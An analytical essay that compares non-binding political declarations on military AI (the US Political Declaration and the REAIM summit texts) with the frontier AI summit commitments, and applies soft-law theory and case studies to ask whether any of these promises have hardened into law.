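# Political declarations on military AI and the frontier AI summit commitments: a comparison

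## Two series of AI summits and how they began

Since 2023, governments have held two series of international summits on artificial intelligence (AI). One covers the use of AI by armed forces, and the other covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that power commercial chatbots and software agents. Both series have produced declarations and action plans endorsed by governments and, in some cases, companies. None of these texts is legally binding.

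The military track has two strands, and both began in The Hague in February 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea started a summit series there called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first summit, the United States unveiled its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (the Political Declaration). The frontier track began nine months later at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government brought together ministers, company executives and researchers. Later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

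### Military AI and frontier AI

Governments working on military AI use the term for much more than weapons that choose their own targets. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) went through the American declaration paragraph by paragraph. Of the two, only Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, had helped to develop it; Jenks is a law professor who also advises the US Army. They wrote that "military AI capabilities" is not a euphemism for AI-enabled weapons. The phrase includes weapons, but also payroll and accounting software, systems that help to decide whom to recruit or promote, programs that combine intelligence and surveillance data, and tools that help commanders make decisions.

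Targeting support falls between the office software and the weapons. A program that sifts drone footage and proposes a target is a decision support system if an officer still decides whether to fire. An autonomous weapon system is commonly described as one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, summarises what governments told the UN secretary-general about military AI in 2025. The governments listed logistics, training, cyber defence, peacekeeping and threat detection among its uses. In many submissions, they placed the greatest risks in combat, where AI supports decisions to use force and can shorten the time available for them.

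The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives the official definition of "frontier AI", which is based on capability. It covers highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the ...". It also covers some narrow systems, meaning AI built for a single purpose, that could cause comparable harm. The countries at Bletchley were most worried about deliberate misuse and loss of human control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

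Because that definition uses the word "today's", a promise about frontier AI covers a set of systems that changes whenever a developer releases a stronger model. The models that were at the frontier in November 2023 are far behind it in December 2026. A promise about military AI, by contrast, still covers a ten-year-old target-recognition program in a defence ministry, because a system remains military AI even after stronger models are released.

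The two categories also overlap, as when an army runs a frontier model on its intelligence reports. The frontier AI summits have mostly avoided such uses. A note to the main text from Paris, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025 may also deal only with non-military uses, as Bruun and colleagues describe.

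### Why governments turned to declarations

Before 2023, diplomats discussed military AI mainly as a question about autonomous weapons, and mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1981 treaty prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, and states add new rules to it through protocols. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, and a group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017.

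The group works by consensus, so it can adopt a text only if no participating state objects. Every member therefore has something close to a veto over the wording of reports and any step towards a treaty. This strongly shapes the group's work. In the mandate for 2024 to 2026, for example, states told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open even whether the result should be legally binding.

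Despite the consensus rule, the group has agreed that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and protects civilians, applies to these weapons, and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. It has had much more trouble agreeing on limits. In 2025, Bruun and colleagues report, its members were still arguing over whether the word "lethal" belonged in the description of the weapons under discussion. In September of that year Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to start negotiating an instrument. Other states answered that existing law was sufficient, and under the consensus rule their refusal was enough to prevent negotiations from starting. The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by vote, without consensus. In December 2025 it voted 164 to 6 for a resolution urging progress on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia voted against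 it, and either could have blocked the same text alone in the CCW.

More than ten years of talks had by then produced no treaty. A non-binding declaration avoided this problem because governments that liked the text could endorse it and the rest could stay out. It could also cover the logistics software, intelligence tools and targeting aids that lay outside the CCW group's remit. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), issued on the day the Political Declaration appeared, traced the motive for the American plan to the CCW expert meetings. The United States has also historically resisted outright bans and preferred a softer approach of "responsible use", according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), an article from a Washington think tank that supported the declaration.

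General-purpose models had no established negotiating forum, so the frontier track did not start from a deadlock. Several bodies were already working on AI in 2023. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had its AI principles, and the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. The G7 came closest to the subject with a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, but China is not a member. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) presents the summit as the first of its kind. It also records that participants expected considerably more powerful models within a year and saw only a narrow window for action. Treaties usually take longer than that to negotiate, but a declaration could be ready for the opening day, as it was at Bletchley.

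### The meetings, 2023 to 2027

The table lists the summits of both tracks in order of date, together with the two versions of the Political Declaration.

| Date | Place | Track | Host or sponsor | Outcome text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–16 February 2023 | The Hague | Military (REAIM) | Netherlands and South Korea | Call to Action |
| 16 February 2023 | The Hague | Military | United States | Political Declaration, first version |
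| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | Frontier | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration |
| November 2023 (announced on the 1st) | No summit | Military | United States | Political Declaration, revised version |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul, mostly online | Frontier | South Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement; Frontier AI Safety Commitments (by companies) |
| September 2024 (opened on the 9th) | Seoul | Military (REAIM) | South Korea | Blueprint for Action |
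| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | Frontier | France | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| 4–5 February 2026 | A Coruña | Military (REAIM) | Spain | Pathways to Action |
| February 2026 (declaration dated 18–19) | New Delhi | Frontier | India | New Delhi Declaration |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva | Frontier | Switzerland | None yet |

The Political Declaration has two dates because no other country publicly signed the first version, which the United States issued in February 2023. CNAS described the United States at that point as "largely speaking alone". In November the State Department released a revised text with a list of endorsing states. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the endorsements on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. Within a single day, governments had backed one non-binding text on military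 AI and another on frontier AI, and many governments backed both.

The UK government noted in its summary of the Bletchley summit that military use was not the main subject on either day, but that Britain and other countries had welcomed the REAIM summit of that February. South Korea had co-hosted that REAIM summit, and in 2024 it became the only country to host both series in the same year, with the AI Seoul Summit on frontier AI in May and a REAIM summit on military AI in September. The two are easy to confuse because "the Seoul summit" can mean either, and people refer to the text from each by the name of the city. The May summit produced the Seoul Declaration, which covers AI safety, innovation and inclusivity, and the September summit produced the Blueprint for Action, which covers the use of AI by armed forces.

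The Paris summit brought the two subjects even closer. It belonged to the frontier series, and its main statement was restricted to civil uses, but it also produced a separate Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Weapon Systems, according to HCSS's *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*. HCSS is a research centre in The Hague with close ties to REAIM.

The third REAIM summit slipped from September 2025 to February 2026, which put it two weeks ahead of New Delhi. Traffic between the tracks had by then begun to run in the other direction too. In the Pathways to Action, REAIM (2026) warned that AI capabilities might advance faster than the methods for checking them, and mentioned artificial general intelligence and even superintelligence. Those are frontier-track worries, and here they stand in a text addressed largely to defence ministries. (The Spanish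 foreign ministry also publishes the Pathways under a second name, the A Coruña Declaration.)

The two series differ in who attends and in what capacity. REAIM describes itself as a state-led initiative that is open to industry, academia and civil society. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026) reports more than 1,500 registered participants at A Coruña and more than 80 delegations from countries and international organisations. Bletchley was much smaller, with about 150 representatives, but companies had a more direct part in it. Seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published their safety policies in the week before the summit. At Seoul in May 2024, companies went further and made pledges in their own names, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The REAIM texts include invitations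 for industry to act, but the endorsements that the Spanish ministry lists for A Coruña all come from states.

On the frontier track, the name of the event has changed with nearly every host. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. The agenda has widened too. At Seoul the organisers had already put innovation and inclusivity beside safety, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). By New Delhi the governments had arranged their declaration around seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and economic growth, and only one dealt with secure and trustworthy AI. The declaration, as reproduced in the Indian government's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the word "frontier". The word appears instead in the name of a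 separate set of voluntary company pledges announced at the same summit, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. "Frontier track" therefore describes the start of the series and the company pledges better than it describes what governments have signed since 2025.

The next summit will be held in Geneva in 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) counts it as the fifth in the series and gives its theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to the Indian news site BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said when he announced the choice of Geneva that the summit would focus on the international law dimensions of AI and on building commonly accepted global rules. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028.

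Parmelin's remark echoed an ambition present on both tracks from the start. American officials described the Political Declaration as the "beginning of a process" that would lead to strong international norms. At Bletchley, several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. Three years on, we can examine what became of those hopes: which governments and companies signed and which refused, what they did after the summits, whether outsiders can check that they kept their promises, and whether any of those promises have become law.

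## What a non-binding commitment is, and what it means for one to harden into law

The governments that endorsed the declarations on military AI and frontier AI made political commitments, which are public promises that a state does not intend to be legally binding. Lawyers usually call these promises soft law, meaning written norms that guide conduct without legal force. Some scholars reject the term because they think law binds by definition. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) instead describes a spectrum from binding treaties to purely political positions, with soft law in between.

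### Treaties, resolutions and company pledges

A political commitment differs from a treaty in the intent of the states that make it. In 2026, the drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the UN body of experts that codifies international law, provisionally adopted a definition of non-legally binding international agreements. The committee chair's statement that June, Fife (2026), *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explains the definition. It covers any written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The committee added "as such" because the agreement may still have some legal relevance, and "under international law" because it may be binding under a country's own law.

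These agreements are becoming more common, and governments want to keep them flexible. In *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, Forteau (2025), the commission's rapporteur on the subject, drew on comments from some 50 delegations, many of which warned the commission against prescribing rules. Malaysia objected even to a list of standard terms or model clauses, because standard wording could limit a state's flexibility.

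A state that does not want an agreement to be legally binding should say so. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) states that lawyers presume a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and human rights in Europe, the parties specified that the text could not be registered with the UN as a treaty would be. A state injured by a breach of a treaty can make a legal claim and ask for reparation, but if a state breaks a political commitment, others can only protest or respond politically.

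The UN General Assembly has no formal power to legislate for states. A state that votes for a resolution shows support for the text but does not necessarily promise anything about its own conduct. The Assembly's 164–6 vote on autonomous weapons in December 2025 therefore created no treaty duty, even for the states that voted in favour.

Company pledges fall outside all of these categories. The International Law Commission's committee deliberately excluded private entities from its definition, and a company cannot join a treaty. National law can still give a pledge legal force. In the United States, for example, the Federal Trade Commission has brought deception cases against companies that broke their published privacy policies. A company's public promise can therefore carry a legal risk at home that a government's summit declaration does not, if the promise is specific and a regulator chooses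 to act.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

International texts differ in important ways beyond whether they are binding. Abbott and colleagues, a group of political scientists and lawyers, measure how "legalized" an arrangement is along three dimensions. The table gives a one-line test for each, with examples from their article.

| Dimension | Test | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Did the states intend to take on a legal duty? | The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, under which an embassy's archives are inviolable | The Helsinki Final Act |
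| Precision | Can an outsider tell from the text whether a given act complies? | The Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer | A labour agreement attached to the North American free trade treaty, with a duty to "provide for high labor standards" |
| Delegation | Does an outside body have authority to interpret or apply the rules? | The European Court of Human Rights | The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere |

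The dimensions vary independently. The 1963 test ban is binding and precise, but the parties gave almost no authority to anyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty binds the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament negotiations "in good faith", a duty so loosely worded that compliance is hard to judge. Agenda 21, a plan for sustainable development that governments adopted in 1992, is detailed but not binding.

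Vague wording matters most where delegation is low. A national legislature can prohibit reckless driving and leave the courts to decide what "reckless" means. Most international agreements have no such court, so states interpret the rules for their own conduct themselves. But more precise rules are not always stricter. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who would normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A sign telling them to drive slowly may slow them down more than a speed limit of 55.

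Scholars disagree about how much of this belongs in the definition of soft law. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, call an arrangement soft if it is weak on any of the three dimensions, so even a vague treaty can count. Guzman and Meyer stay closer to the ordinary legal distinction between binding and non-binding texts. Their narrower meaning is more useful for deciding whether a promise has become law, because under the broader one a declaration would become "harder" whenever governments added detail to it, even if nobody had a new legal duty.

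Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of the three dimensions. A state can ignore a treaty or keep a political promise for years, and including compliance would make it impossible to ask whether legal form changes behaviour.

### Why states choose informal agreements

Guzman and Meyer found the popularity of soft law puzzling. They wrote that it would be surprising if General Motors negotiated a contract with its main suppliers and then declared it unenforceable. States often do the equivalent and often treat the result as final.

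States make informal agreements partly for convenience. In *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991), Charles Lipson argued that such agreements appeal to states because they are quick and quiet, avoid the political obstacles of ratification, and are easy to change or renounce. States use them even for major matters, as when the United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis. Secrecy can also be an attraction, and Lipson mentions a secret 1951 accord between the United States and Israel on intelligence cooperation. But secrecy cannot explain the AI declarations, because governments published them and wanted attention for them.

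Guzman and Meyer doubt that ratification explains much about why governments choose soft law. A British-style government normally controls its parliament, many authoritarian governments face no real legislative check, and even an American president can make some binding agreements without the Senate. They are also sceptical that governments choose soft law just because they dislike risk, since a state that can easily abandon its promise has to accept that its partners can do the same.

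Their own explanation starts from the harm caused by broken promises. In an ordinary contract dispute, one company pays damages and the other receives them. When a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation, but the injured state does not gain what the violator lost. If the injured state retaliates, both may be worse off. A treaty deters more violations than a political commitment does, but it also makes the remaining violations more harmful. States should therefore choose a political commitment when the扩 expected harm added by a treaty outweighs the benefit of stronger deterrence.

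States may also prefer a non-binding text because they don't know whether today's rule will still make sense in five years and want to be able to change it without a full renegotiation. Changing a treaty can give every party an effective veto. *Soft Law as Delegation* (Meyer 2009) points out that with a non-binding text, a state with a strong interest in the subject can depart from the old rule with fewer consequences and try to bring the others along. This is more efficient but less equal, because it weakens the protection each state gets from a veto, and it also makes ordinary cheating less risky.

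A government may also accept more demanding terms if they are non-binding, a point on which Guzman and Meyer agree with the legal scholar Kal Raustiala. A strict political commitment might then change behaviour more than a weak treaty would. States sometimes intend soft law as a step towards a treaty, but Shaffer and Pollack cite Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's view that it is often preferable in its own right. If a declaration has not led to a treaty after several years, that does not necessarily mean the declaration failed.

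### Why states keep promises that do not bind them

SALT II, a Soviet-American treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons, shows how reciprocity can sustain an agreement, at least for a time. President Jimmy Carter signed it in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. The Reagan administration rejected any legal obligation, then announced that it would respect the limits as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Both countries did so for several years. In a 1984 report to Congress, cited in Lipson's article, Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating its "political commitments" as well as its legal obligations. He abandoned the SALT II limits in 1986. The promise had worked mainly because each side could respond in kind and monitor the other's missiles.

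Reputation is a limited restraint on states. A state that breaks its word may find it harder to reach agreements later, but a large state has thousands of commitments, so its reputation seldom depends on one of them, and other governments may never learn of a violation. Guzman and Meyer note that without a neutral judge, an injured state may also struggle to convince others that its partner was at fault. This is a particular problem for promises about software, because inspectors cannot count software in satellite images.

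Courts and officials can also give a political text legal significance without turning it into a treaty. Several countries incorporated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 into their constitutions. Fife reports that some commission members think a non-binding agreement can serve as evidence of how states understand a treaty they have already joined. The World Bank's internal environmental policies become legally binding on a borrower when the bank writes them into a loan agreement. A government could similarly bind a supplier by copying a political commitment into a procurement contract.

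### Three tests for hardening

Hardening is the process by which the content of a non-binding text becomes a legal duty. To show that it has happened, we need evidence of three things:

- **Binding instrument.** A treaty, statute, regulation or other legally binding rule exists and applies to someone.
- **Matching content.** The rule requires substantially what the earlier text promised. A law on the same general subject is not enough.
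- **Influence.** There is evidence that the earlier promise helped to produce the rule or shape its wording.

Influence is usually the hardest to establish. A ministry might write a policy, persuade other governments to endorse it in a declaration, and later put the same policy into a regulation. The regulation would match the declaration, but both would have come from the original policy. Good evidence includes a reference to the declaration in the new law, negotiating records, and an official explanation of why the drafters chose particular words. The order of events also helps, since a rule in force before the declaration cannot have resulted from it.

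Raustiala makes a related distinction between compliance and effectiveness. A state complies with a rule if its conduct matches the rule, whatever the reason. The rule is effective only if it caused a change in conduct. Testing whether a commitment influenced a later law requires the same caution, because the law may match the commitment for other reasons.

A non-binding commitment can harden through a treaty or through domestic law, which are the two ways Meyer describes soft law acquiring legal effect. When states put the promise into a treaty, they owe the duty to one another. A government can also put it into a domestic statute, a regulation or a binding military directive. A directive can seriously constrain soldiers and officials, who may face discipline for disobeying it, but it gives other states no legal claim. The government that issued it can usually change it without asking anyone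 abroad.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example of the international route. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1948 as a statement of aspirations. States later turned many of its principles into binding duties in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which opened for signature in 1966. Three cases from trade and security show how much the results can vary.

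### A voluntary procedure that became a treaty

In the 1980s, exporters were selling pesticides and industrial chemicals that their own governments had banned or severely restricted. Many importing countries had little information about the risks. In 1989 the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN Environment Programme introduced a voluntary procedure called prior informed consent. An importing government received information about a listed chemical and decided whether to accept future shipments. Exporting governments were expected to respect that decision.

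Governments made the procedure binding through the Rotterdam Convention, adopted in September 1998 and in force since 2004. The treaty closely matches the earlier system. Importing countries still decide whether to accept a listed chemical, but exporting parties now have a legal duty to make their exporters respect the decision. The preamble names the voluntary procedure, and Article 8 provides a way to bring its chemicals into the new one, which is evidence that the earlier procedure influenced the treaty.

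This is a clear case of hardening by the international route. Governments had already spent years using a specific procedure, with a list of chemicals and two agencies to run it, so the treaty's negotiators had much less to invent than drafters of broad principles do.

### An informal regime applied through export law

The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987, when the G7 countries agreed on common guidelines for exports of missiles and related equipment. Its members, now 35 countries, apply the strictest limits to complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The regime has never become a treaty, and each government decides for itself whether to grant an export licence.

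The regime has hardened into law through the domestic route but not the international one. In 1990 the US Congress passed a law providing for sanctions on companies that trade improperly in items on the regime's list, and the law defined the regime by reference to the 1987 policy statement. The European Union explicitly includes the regime's controls in the list attached to its binding regulation on exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

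The match is less complete for the guidelines than for the list of goods, because licensing officials keep some discretion and governments can change how they apply the guidelines. In 2020 the United States decided to treat certain large but relatively slow drones under the regime's more permissive category, after other members had not agreed to change the rules. Meyer's theory predicts this kind of unilateral adjustment. A government that relaxes its licensing policy breaks no treaty, even though a company that exports without a licence can break the law.

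### Good practices for private military companies

The Montreux Document of 2008 is an expressly non-binding text on private military and security companies in armed conflict. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led the work, and 17 states supported the original text. One part restates existing international law, and the other sets out good practices, such as checking a company's record and training before hiring or licensing it.

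The Montreux Document has not led to a treaty on private military and security companies. In 2010 the UN Human Rights Council set up a working group to consider a binding framework, but a decade later governments still had not agreed on one. Some of the document's content did become binding in Swiss law, but indirectly, through an industry code. Under a 2013 Swiss law, security companies that operate abroad from Switzerland must join an international code of conduct, which the industry had adopted in 2010. Companies that sign the code endorse the principles of the Montreux Document.

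Part of the Montreux Document restates duties that states already had under the Geneva Conventions, so the binding force of those duties does not count as hardening. The same is true when governments declare that the existing laws of war apply to a new technology. Hardening would require a new legal duty that goes beyond those laws.

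## What states promised about military AI

In the texts on military AI, governments combined reminders of the existing laws of war with promises about testing, training and oversight that those laws do not spell out. Most of the detailed promises are in the Political Declaration, which is two pages long. The three REAIM texts are longer and cover more subjects, but until 2026 they contained little that a defence ministry could act on directly.

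### The ten measures of the Political Declaration

The November 2023 version, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has an opening paragraph of general principles, ten measures lettered A to J, and six closing commitments. The measures are worded as what states "should" do, and the commitments as what endorsing states "will" do. The first commitment is to "implement these measures", so endorsing governments made a firm, though purely political, promise to follow a list of recommendations.

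Measure A is general: states should make sure that their armed forces adopt and implement the principles. The other nine are more specific.

On legal compliance, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews". Legal reviews are only an example, so a state can choose something else. In their commentary, Steene and Jenks mention training in the law of armed conflict and a system for reporting violations. Under the same measure, states should "also consider" how AI could help them protect civilians.

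Senior officials should oversee AI with "high-consequence applications", a term the drafters left undefined. The measure covers development and deployment but not use. Steene and Jenks give the example of Pentagon directive 3000.09, under which senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

States should also take "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias". Steene and Jenks defend the words "unintended" and "minimize". Some bias is intended, since an army may want its promotion software to favour air defence officers or people who speak a particular language. The drafters wrote "minimize" rather than "eliminate" because nobody can remove all unintended bias.

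Under the transparency measure, a system's methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be transparent to, and auditable by, a state's own "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks confirm that the drafters did not mean to give access to anyone outside the defence establishment. The measure gives allies, journalists and human rights groups no right to see this material.

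Under two of the measures, personnel should exercise "appropriate care", and those who use AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits. The training should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking about it.

Under the measures on defined uses and testing, a system should have "explicit, well-defined uses", and a state should test it within those uses throughout its life. The testing should be "appropriate and rigorous", which Steene and Jenks take to mean stricter when a failure could do more damage. If a system keeps learning after deployment, the state should also check that its critical safety features have not degraded.

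Finally, states should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". Steene and Jenks give the example of space rockets, whose monitoring software can trigger self-destruction faster than a human controller could.

Six of the ten measures use "appropriate" or "appropriately". A flexible word makes sense in a text that covers both payroll software and missiles, because errors in the two call for different precautions. But each government decides for itself what is appropriate, and no outside body can overrule it.

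### What changed between February and November 2023

The February version had twelve guidelines, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces in full. The drafters later removed the guideline on nuclear weapons and moved the one on continued discussions into the closing commitments. The new text still promises to continue discussions, now with the firmer verb "will", although CNAS wrote that it had abandoned that promise. Other changes are easy to miss without a side-by-side comparison.

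| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | States should keep humans in control of decisions to use them | No mention |
| Human judgment | Appropriate care includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" alone |
| Principles for military AI | "adopt, publish, and implement" | "adopt and implement" |
| Deactivation | States should "design and engineer" systems so that they can disengage or deactivate them | One example of a possible safeguard |
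| Exports | Future talks should cover exports of military AI | No mention |
| Audit | Auditable methods, data and documentation | Transparent as well as auditable, but only to the state's own defence personnel |
| Automation bias | No mention | Training should reduce it |

The biggest loss was the nuclear paragraph, under which states would "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to" decisions on using nuclear weapons. CNAS attributes its removal to countries without such weapons, many of which thought that agreeing to limits on nuclear weapons would help legitimise them. The removal did not change American policy, because the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already included the rule and the United States had made a similar joint statement with Britain and France. But it lost a chance to extend the rule to other nuclear powers. According to CNAS, India, Pakistan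 and Israel had made no statement about human control of their nuclear weapons as of March 2024.

CNAS judged every other change to be an improvement or very minor, which seems too generous. Without the phrase about human judgment, the text has no measure specifying how far a human must be involved in a decision to use force. The nearest provisions are a reference to a "responsible human chain of command and control" and the training measure. The weaker wording on deactivation also matters, because a state can now choose a different safeguard. In the opening paragraph of the February text, the U.S. State Department (2023) wanted states to apply the measures "across the life cycle" of a system, but the November text changed this to "at relevant stages".

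Some changes strengthened the text. Auditors inside a defence ministry now have a clearer basis for asking to understand a system as well as inspect it. States no longer promise to publish their principles, but they promise to "release appropriate information" about how they are implementing the Declaration.

### From the Call to Action to the Pathways

The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) promises much less. Seven of its 25 paragraphs begin with "We recognise" and four with "We invite". Its strongest promise about conduct is to "work to ensure" that people stay answerable for the decisions they make with AI. Supporters also affirmed that rules for data protection and quality should be in place from the early design phase, and invited states to write national strategies. They warned against adopting AI too early, without enough testing, and against adopting it too late and falling behind militarily.

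The Call to Action does not mention nuclear weapons or legal reviews of weapons. One reason for its general wording may be that its intended supporters included companies and universities as well as governments, and a university has no weapons to review.

The Blueprint for Action, which REAIM (2024) issued in Seoul, restored the nuclear rule that the Americans had dropped, in almost the same words. It added that the rule was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which probably made it easier to accept for governments worried about legitimising the weapons. The Blueprint also covers preventing AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and lists uses that deserve particular attention, including AI-enabled weapons, decision support in combat, and cyber operations.

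Supporters of the Blueprint acknowledged a need for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force", and said that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". The background page for REAIM's 2026 summit describes the Blueprint as a set of principles to ensure "meaningful human control", but that phrase is not in the Blueprint. Campaigners use "meaningful" to describe a minimum standard, whereas a government can decide for itself what involvement is "appropriate".

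South Korean officials said at the time that the Blueprint covered much of the same ground as the American declaration, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*. The Blueprint is weaker on testing, because the Declaration says states should test their systems, whereas the Blueprint's supporters committed only to further discussion of measures such as testing protocols. They encouraged "effective legal review procedures" but did not describe any. They also stressed that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, welcomed the passages on nuclear weapons, legal review and data, but criticised the lack of guidance or resources for carrying them out.

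The Pathways to Action of 2026 partly addressed that criticism. REAIM wrote that it was time to put the earlier principles into practice, and many of the 28 paragraphs describe work that a defence ministry could start on. The ministry could give operators structured training before they use a system, build testing into procurement rules, limit each system to the uses for which it has been validated, keep audit trails, set up incident reporting, and appoint a chief responsible AI officer. The paragraph on legal reviews now begins with "Conduct", though the reviews need only be consistent with a state's existing legal obligations and national procedures.

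The Pathways say that decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", which is clearer than anything in the Declaration on this point. But they omit the Blueprint's phrase about control over the use of force. They also omit the nuclear rule, although an expert commission set up after the first summit had recommended a binding agreement on it.

RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) attributes the nuclear omission to nuclear-armed states, which do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. As evidence, it notes that all of them voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. This is almost the opposite of CNAS's explanation for 2023, which is that states without nuclear weapons objected. The two explanations could both be right, since they concern different texts. However, a vote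 on a whole resolution is only indirect evidence of how states view the omitted rule, which the United States, Britain and France had already publicly accepted.

### How the national security clauses work

The phrase "consistent with national security" appears twice in the Pathways, once qualifying the sharing of information about policies, legal review methods and risk assessments, and once qualifying visits to facilities. Both measures are on a list of confidence-building measures that states would take "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate". A government that refuses to share its legal review method can therefore say that the measure was voluntary, that sharing was not appropriate, or that national security prevented it, and nobody has the authority to reject any of these answers.

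The national security clause does not apply to testing, training, legal reviews or audit trails, so a state cannot use it to justify leaving a system untested, though it can use it to keep the test results secret. The Call to Action has a similar clause for companies, which should share good practices while "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial secrets. Neither the Blueprint nor the Declaration has a national security clause, but the word "appropriate" in the Declaration's promise to "release appropriate information" has much the same effect.

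### Scoring the four texts

The table applies the three dimensions of legalisation, obligation, precision and delegation, to the final Declaration and the REAIM texts.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (November 2023) | Low: no legal duty, though endorsers say they "will" implement the measures | Low to medium: the tasks are specific, but each state sets the standard | None: endorsers only hold discussions with one another |
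| Call to Action (2023) | Low: mainly acknowledgements and invitations | Low: few sentences describe an act that a state could fail to perform | None: supporters promise only further dialogue |
| Blueprint for Action (2024) | Low: supporters "commit" only to discussion and cooperation | Low: the principles name important subjects but no procedures | None: no institution interprets or applies it |
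| Pathways to Action (2026) | Low: its recommendations are invitations | Medium in parts: an auditor could check for an audit trail or a training phase | None: future hosts are to "build on these efforts" |

The Pathways have the most practical detail, but the Declaration commits states more firmly. States that endorsed the Pathways invited all stakeholders, including themselves, to take the listed steps. A government that did not test its military AI would therefore break a commitment if it had endorsed the Declaration, but not if it had endorsed only the Pathways.

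### A target-recommendation system under the Declaration

Suppose an army buys a program that combines drone video, phone locations and intercepted messages to produce a ranked list of people and buildings to attack. An intelligence officer checks each entry, and a commander approves the strike. Similar systems are in use. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes reports that US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, combined with Anthropic's Claude model, to identify priority targets in the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026.

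If the army's government has endorsed the Declaration, senior officials should oversee the purchase, because a targeting program is a high-consequence application. The ministry should write down what the program is for, and its own auditors should be able to examine the supplier's data and design documents. Engineers should look for unintended bias, such as the program flagging more people in one district only because the army has more sensors there.

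Testing should be strict, since an error could kill civilians. Under the measure, both the officers who operate AI and the commanders who approve its use need training. Armies should also have a plan for when an AI system behaves unexpectedly.

A state would clearly contradict the Declaration if it trained nobody or accepted a program that its own auditors could not examine. Changing the program's purpose without defining and testing the new use would also be a problem. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) describes a real change of this kind, in which Maven started as a tool for analysing video and operators later adapted it for targeting through experimentation.

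But the same state could leave out a great deal and still be consistent with the text:

- **A formal weapons review.** The ministry could classify the program as an intelligence tool and choose legal training as its "appropriate step".
- **A maximum error rate.** The ministry must test the program, but it decides which results are good enough.
- **A minimum time for human review.** The officer could receive good training on automation bias and then have 20 seconds for each name.
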